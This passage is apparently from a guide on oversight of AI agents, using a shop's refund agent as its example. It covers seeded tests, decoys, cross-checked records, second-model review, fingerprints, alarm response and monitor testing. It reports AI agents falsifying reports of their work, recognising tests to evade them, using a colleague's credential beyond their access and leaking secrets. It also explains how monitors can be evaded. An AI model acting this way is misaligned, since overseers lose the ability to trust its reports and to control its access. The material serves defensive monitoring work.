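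## Seeded tests, independent checks and the response to an alarm

After an update or a change in the agent's work, the shop may have no reliable baseline. It can still check the agent by giving it cases to which the shop already knows the right answer. A seeded test is an artificial case of this kind mixed into real work.

AWS calls its seeded tests honeypot cases and puts them into a small share of an agent's live traffic. For each test, the designers list the tools the agent should call, the order of the calls and the tools it must not call. The system compares this list with what the agent did and ignores the wording of its answer, which can vary even when nothing is wrong. For the refund agent, a test might be a letter from an invented customer with a hidden instruction to pay a new bank account. The agent should open the letter, fetch the customer's account, check the order and then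 stop.

AWS treats any mismatch with the list as a real anomaly, but a list that is too strict can also flag harmless differences. A sound agent might look up the order before the account, for example. If it departs from the list harmlessly in one test out of 100 and takes ten tests a day, the shop gets a false alarm about every ten days. The shop can reduce false alarms by specifying the sequence only where it matters, such as requiring a comparison before any payment. The payment service also has to recognise test cases so that it never pays them, but the agent must not be able to tell which cases are tests.

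### How many tests it takes

Suppose a share f of the agent's cases are tests, and a compromised agent fails each test with probability q. Any one case then exposes the agent with probability fq, because it has to be a test and the agent has to fail it. The chance that at least one of the next n cases exposes the agent is

1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ

If f is 1 per cent and q is 0.5, this chance reaches 95 per cent after about 600 cases. The average wait is 200 cases, or about five hours for a shop that handles 1,000 a day around the clock.

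| Share of tests (f) | Chance of failing a test (q) | Cases for 95% detection | Time at 1,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | about 120 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 0.5 | about 600 | 14 hours |
| 1% | 0.05 | about 6,000 | 6 days |
| 1% | 0 | no number is enough | never |

The shop chooses f but can only guess q, which depends on what has gone wrong. A thief who uses the agent's key directly never receives the tests, so q is zero. It is also close to zero for a hidden instruction that affects one session and disappears when the agent restarts. Models also sometimes recognise tests. An agent that recognises nine in ten and passes those, but fails half of the rest, has a q of only 0.05.

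More realistic tests should raise q. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, built theirs from real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They cut each session partway through and had a second model continue it, playing the user and inventing the tools' replies, to put a temptation in front of the agent. A judge model then compared the continued sessions with other real ones, in pairs, and picked the continued session as more realistic 42 per cent of the time. The rate was 43 per cent for the original sessions and 29 per cent for scenarios invented from scratch.

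In five of the 900 continued sessions, the agent hinted in writing that it was suspicious, but it never stated outright that it was in a test. An agent can also suspect a test without writing so. Some agents never came across the temptation, which also lowers q. The shop could copy the method by taking a closed case with a genuine letter, replacing the customer's details and changing the account that would receive the money.

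### Decoys

A decoy is a false credential or record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), Spitzner described four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. Juels and Rivest later proposed decoy passwords, which alert the defender when a thief cracks a stolen password file and tries one of the decoys.

Decoys work well against someone who copies data in bulk. If 10 of the shop's 10,000 customer accounts are fake, a thief who copies 3,000 at random has a 97 per cent chance of opening at least one fake. The refund agent opens only the accounts of customers who write in, so it should never open a fake one. Compiling the monthly sales report would open all ten unless the shop excluded them.

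An alarm is more reliable when uncompromised agents rarely use decoys. Suppose one session in 10,000 is compromised, and a compromised agent uses a decoy half the time. If an uncompromised agent uses a decoy in one session in a million, 98 per cent of alarms are true, but the share falls to 5 per cent if the rate is one session in a thousand.

Agents that explore may be closer to the second figure. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent's own credential stopped working while a colleague's was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. The scenario was designed to tempt them, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. Agents can be careless with secrets even without temptation. In *SNARE* (2026), all four combinations of coding agent and model shown leaked real production credentials during a harmless data-migration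 task.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys against agents that were trying to export protected records from a mock service. In the first runs, an agent ignored every decoy because a real key was exposed, and it took that instead. Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the service, with 20 runs of each.

| Version of the service | Runs in which the agent exported the records | Runs in which the system cut the agent off |
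|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 | 0 |
| Exposed key removed | 0 | 0 |
| Exposed key replaced by a decoy | 0 | 19 |

The prevention came entirely from removing the real key. The decoy added an alarm that identified the attacker, and it worked because it was placed where the attacker was bound to look. In a later run, however, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key chose the decoy instead, and the system cut it off too. The models were small and the service was artificial, so the result of 19 out of 20 may not carry over to stronger agents.

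Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) reports that agents set off the company's decoys every time in internal tests. Thinkst, which sells decoys, does not say how many runs it did. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out that attacking agents can recognise decoy systems and avoid them. In trials by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, 90 per cent of organisations preferred to keep their decoys secret, although Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* mentions evidence that intruders who know about decoys become less confident. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports that the trials have had positive results so far, but that decoys could also create a false sense of security.

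Keeping real credentials away from the agent can reduce false alarms. In the prototype from *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), the software that runs the tools holds the real credentials, and the model sees only decoys. The tools still work normally, and a decoy in the model's answer indicates a leak. The prototype does not check credentials that the agent passes to a tool, which is a serious gap for an agent that does most of its work through tools.

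### Records from outside the agent

An agent's report of its own work is weak evidence, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs. The shop can check the refund agent's reports with an ordinary program that compares three lists every hour: the refunds the agent reported, the payments that passed through the gateway, and the payments that left the bank account.

A bank payment that never passed through the gateway suggests that someone is using a stolen key. A refund that the agent reported but the bank never paid is a false report of success. If all three lists match, the money went where the agent said, but the customer may still have lied about the lamp.

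The comparison should include records from the services behind the agent's tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may act outside the area an organisation monitors. For example, when the email tool secretly copied messages to a second address, an agent using it would have logged one recipient, but the delivery service's records would probably have shown two.

The agent must not be able to change the records used for the comparison. Ghifiardi's system stored its logs as a hash chain, in which each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry makes the later codes wrong. But the logs had no digital signature, so someone able to replace the whole log could recalculate every code. The shop would need to sign its log or regularly send the latest code to a system that the agent cannot reach.

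### A second model

Matching records do not show that a refund was justified. To check whether it was, the shop can have a second model decide a sample of the cases again without seeing the first decision. Volunteer computing projects have long used a similar check. SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search for signals from extraterrestrial life, originally sent each job to two computers and accepted the result only if they agreed. If they disagreed, a third computer did the job.

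Running each job on two computers to check the results used half the project's computing power, according to *SETI@home* (2025). The project therefore gradually exempted computers that had returned several verified results in a row, though it still repeated some of their jobs at random. A computer that failed one of these checks lost its exemption until it had returned a number of valid results. This is a trust tier in which a good record reduces one kind of check without ending it.

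SETI@home had to tolerate small differences between correct results because processors round numbers differently. Two language models will also word their reasons differently, so the shop should compare only the decision, the amount and the card.

The two checkers also need to be independent. *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) notes that duplicating work fails if both participants collude. Two copies of one model can fail together even without colluding, so a model from another developer is a better second checker.

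Suppose the second model repeats 5 per cent of cases and disagrees with 80 per cent of the fraudulent refunds it sees. The formula for seeded tests still applies, with f at 5 per cent and q at 0.8, but n now counts only fraudulent refunds. It takes about 73 of them to reach a 95 per cent chance of detection, a loss of about $3,300 at $45 each.

### Fingerprints of the approved version

A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. When the shop approves a version of the agent, it can store the fingerprints of the model, the standing prompt and every tool. If any fingerprint later changes, even because of an unannounced update, the gateway blocks the agent until a person approves the new version.

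The reviewer may still approve a bad update. SolarWinds' customers received exactly the file the company had issued, so its fingerprint would have matched. Many shops rent their model from a supplier and cannot calculate its fingerprint, so they rely on the supplier to announce changes. An unannounced update might not trigger AWS's release tests either. These fingerprints also do not cover a false note in the agent's memory.

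The table compares these methods against the four ways an agent goes wrong.

| Method | Stolen identity | Prompt injection | Altered model, prompt or tool | The agent's own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded tests | Miss it, because the thief bypasses the agent | Catch it if the effect lasts into later cases | Catch it unless the change waits for a special trigger | Catch common errors, and misconduct if the agent doesn't recognise the test |
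| Decoys | Catch a thief who looks around | Catch it if the instructions send the agent after secrets | Catch a component that collects secrets | Catch an agent that oversteps, with some false alarms |
| Outside records | Catch payments that the agent never reported | Miss a refund that the agent reports accurately | Catch hidden messages or payments | Catch false reports of success |
| Second model | Catches payments with no case behind them, if it samples from bank records | Catches some, but the same letter may fool it | Catches many wrong decisions | Catches many mistakes |
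| Fingerprints | Miss it | Miss it | Catch any change to a file the shop can inspect | Miss it |

Prompt injection is the hardest of the four to catch. Every method that can detect it works only under a condition the attacker may be able to avoid, so the shop still needs firm limits on what an exposed agent can do.

### What to do after an alarm

When AWS's system demotes an agent for a low safety score, it also reinstalls the last version that passed the release tests. For emergencies, it has a single rule that denies every tool call and usually takes effect within seconds. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for a manual switch that stops an agent in under a second and a circuit breaker that halts it automatically after repeated failures. It also wants operators to be able to cancel all of an agent's sessions.

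The right response depends on the cause. If a thief has the agent's key, the shop must revoke it, because demoting the agent still leaves the thief with whatever the lower tier allows, and reinstalling the agent's software leaves the key valid. After a prompt injection, the shop should end the session, clear the agent's memory and set the letter aside. Otherwise the restored agent may read the letter and do the same thing again. Rollback is most useful against a bad update, provided the older version is sound. SolarWinds' intruders were in its systems for about 15 months, so the last version to pass a test could already have contained their changes.

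When the cause is unclear, the shop can stop the agent first and investigate afterwards. But the investigation may be unreliable if the agent has falsified its records. SANS, a security training organisation, quotes a co-author of a post-mortem on the Hugging Face incident, who advises rebuilding systems from copies known to be good instead of reconstructing an attack path that may be partly invented.

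In Ghifiardi's cloud test, the system automatically refused the attacker's next request within about 0.3 seconds of the login that set off a decoy. A separate legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The 0.3-second figure comes from a single run with no other load, so a busy system may be slower.

### Work that others accepted

Stopping the agent does not correct what it has already done. In the agencies' procurement scenario, other agents relied on the compromised agent's output, so their own decisions may be wrong. The shop should use its record of delegation chains to list every decision that depended on the compromised agent, including decisions by sound agents.

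Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* describes a volunteer computing system that includes this step. The system checks a random share of each worker's results. When it catches a saboteur, it cancels all of that worker's results, has other workers redo the jobs and bars the saboteur from returning. Suppose 5 per cent of workers are saboteurs, each worker handles 50 jobs, and the system checks 10 per cent of results. By Sarmenta's approximate formula, at most 0.4 per cent of accepted results are wrong on average, while computing time rises by about 11 per cent.

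The protection is weaker if a saboteur can come back under a new name, so the shop should make sure that an agent restarted under another identity stays demoted. The shop also can't redo a payment as easily as a calculation, so its review may find losses it can't recover.

The seeded-test formula gives a rough guide to how many past cases to review when a test exposes a compromised agent. With f at 1 per cent and q at 0.5, a compromise has a 95 per cent chance of being exposed within 600 cases, so reviewing the agent's last 600 cases will usually reach back to when the compromise began. At one minute a case, the review takes ten hours. If q may be lower, the review should go back further.

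### Estimating the loss

The speed of the response matters as much as the speed of detection. A rough estimate of the loss is

loss ≈ harm per action × (detection delay + response delay)

with both delays counted in actions. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 cases a day, and after a compromise 16 per cent of them end in a fraudulent refund of $45. The average harm is 0.16 × $45 = $7.20 per case. A CUSUM that observes every call takes about 55 cases to detect a change of this size, while seeded tests with f at 1 per cent and q at 0.5 take an average of 200.

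| Method of detection | Automatic stop within a minute | A clerk stops the agent after an hour | Nobody acts for 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | $400 | $700 | $14,800 |
| Seeded tests | $1,400 | $1,700 | $15,800 |

The better detector saves the shop about $1,000 in every column, but a weekend without a response costs far more. If the shop has raised the agent's limit and each fraudulent refund is $450, every figure is ten times larger.

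A large company can take days to respond to an attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began revoking the affected credentials on 19 July, eight days after the agents had taken data from Hugging Face.

The estimate assumes that harm builds up steadily. It fails when one action, such as making a $5,000 payment or copying the whole customer database, does most of the damage.

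### The cost of a wrong stop

An automatic stop also halts sound agents when the alarm is false. Suppose stopping the refund agent for an hour, until a clerk can look, delays 42 refunds and costs the shop $2 in goodwill for each, or $84. Leaving a compromised agent running for that hour costs about $300. If p is the chance that the agent is compromised, stopping it is worthwhile when

p × $300 > (1 − p) × $84

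which is true when p is above 22 per cent. In an earlier example, the chance of a compromise was 17 per cent after one alarm and 98 per cent after two. With those figures, the shop should wait for the second alarm. If each fraudulent refund is $450, the threshold falls to about 3 per cent, and the shop should stop the agent at the first alarm. An agent with a higher payment limit therefore needs a quicker stop.

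For a critical agent the calculation can go the other way. If stopping it costs $10,000 an hour and leaving it compromised costs $3,000, the shop should be at least 77 per cent sure that the agent is compromised before stopping it. Nitin Pillai of Appgate, a security company, told a conference in December that people may respond too slowly to prevent theft, MeriTalk reports. Appgate is developing an automatic kill switch but is not proposing it for every case. Organisations could keep human oversight for mission-critical systems so that false alarms do not shut them down.

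Stopping part of an agent's work is often better than stopping all of it or none of it. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and reversible, such as cutting off one client for 15 minutes. The shop could hold all payments while the agent continues to look up orders and answer simple questions. Partial stops also limit how much an attacker can disrupt the agent by setting off alarms on purpose.

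Before the alarm comes, someone must have the authority to stop the agent. The post-mortem's co-author recommends a named human owner for each agent and advance permission to shut it down. The shop should also practise working without the agent, because a manager who has no other way to issue refunds will be reluctant to stop it.

### Who watches the monitor

The monitor is itself a trusted component, and when it raises no alarms, it may be broken or there may be no problems to report. The shop can test it by planting a record of an obviously bad payment every day and checking that an alarm follows, which would reveal a broken monitor within about a day. A signal that the monitor sends every minute, with an alarm if the signal stops, would reveal a crash sooner but would not detect a monitor that runs and misses everything.

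A monitor can also give an attacker another way in. Ghifiardi found a flaw in the lab's monitoring hub that could have let the hub reach other internal machines. The shop's monitor should therefore be able to read records and stop the agent, but not issue payments or change the logs. If the monitor is a language model, it may also follow instructions in the hostile letters it reads.

The agencies recommend regularly testing whether an agent can evade its monitors. Adding a monitor for each monitor could go on indefinitely, so for the last check the shop can use something simple enough for a person to understand completely, such as a short program that adds up the day's payments at the bank and blocks any that would take the total over a fixed limit. Someone other than the agent's owner should control that limit, so that the person who wants the agent to keep working cannot raise it alone.
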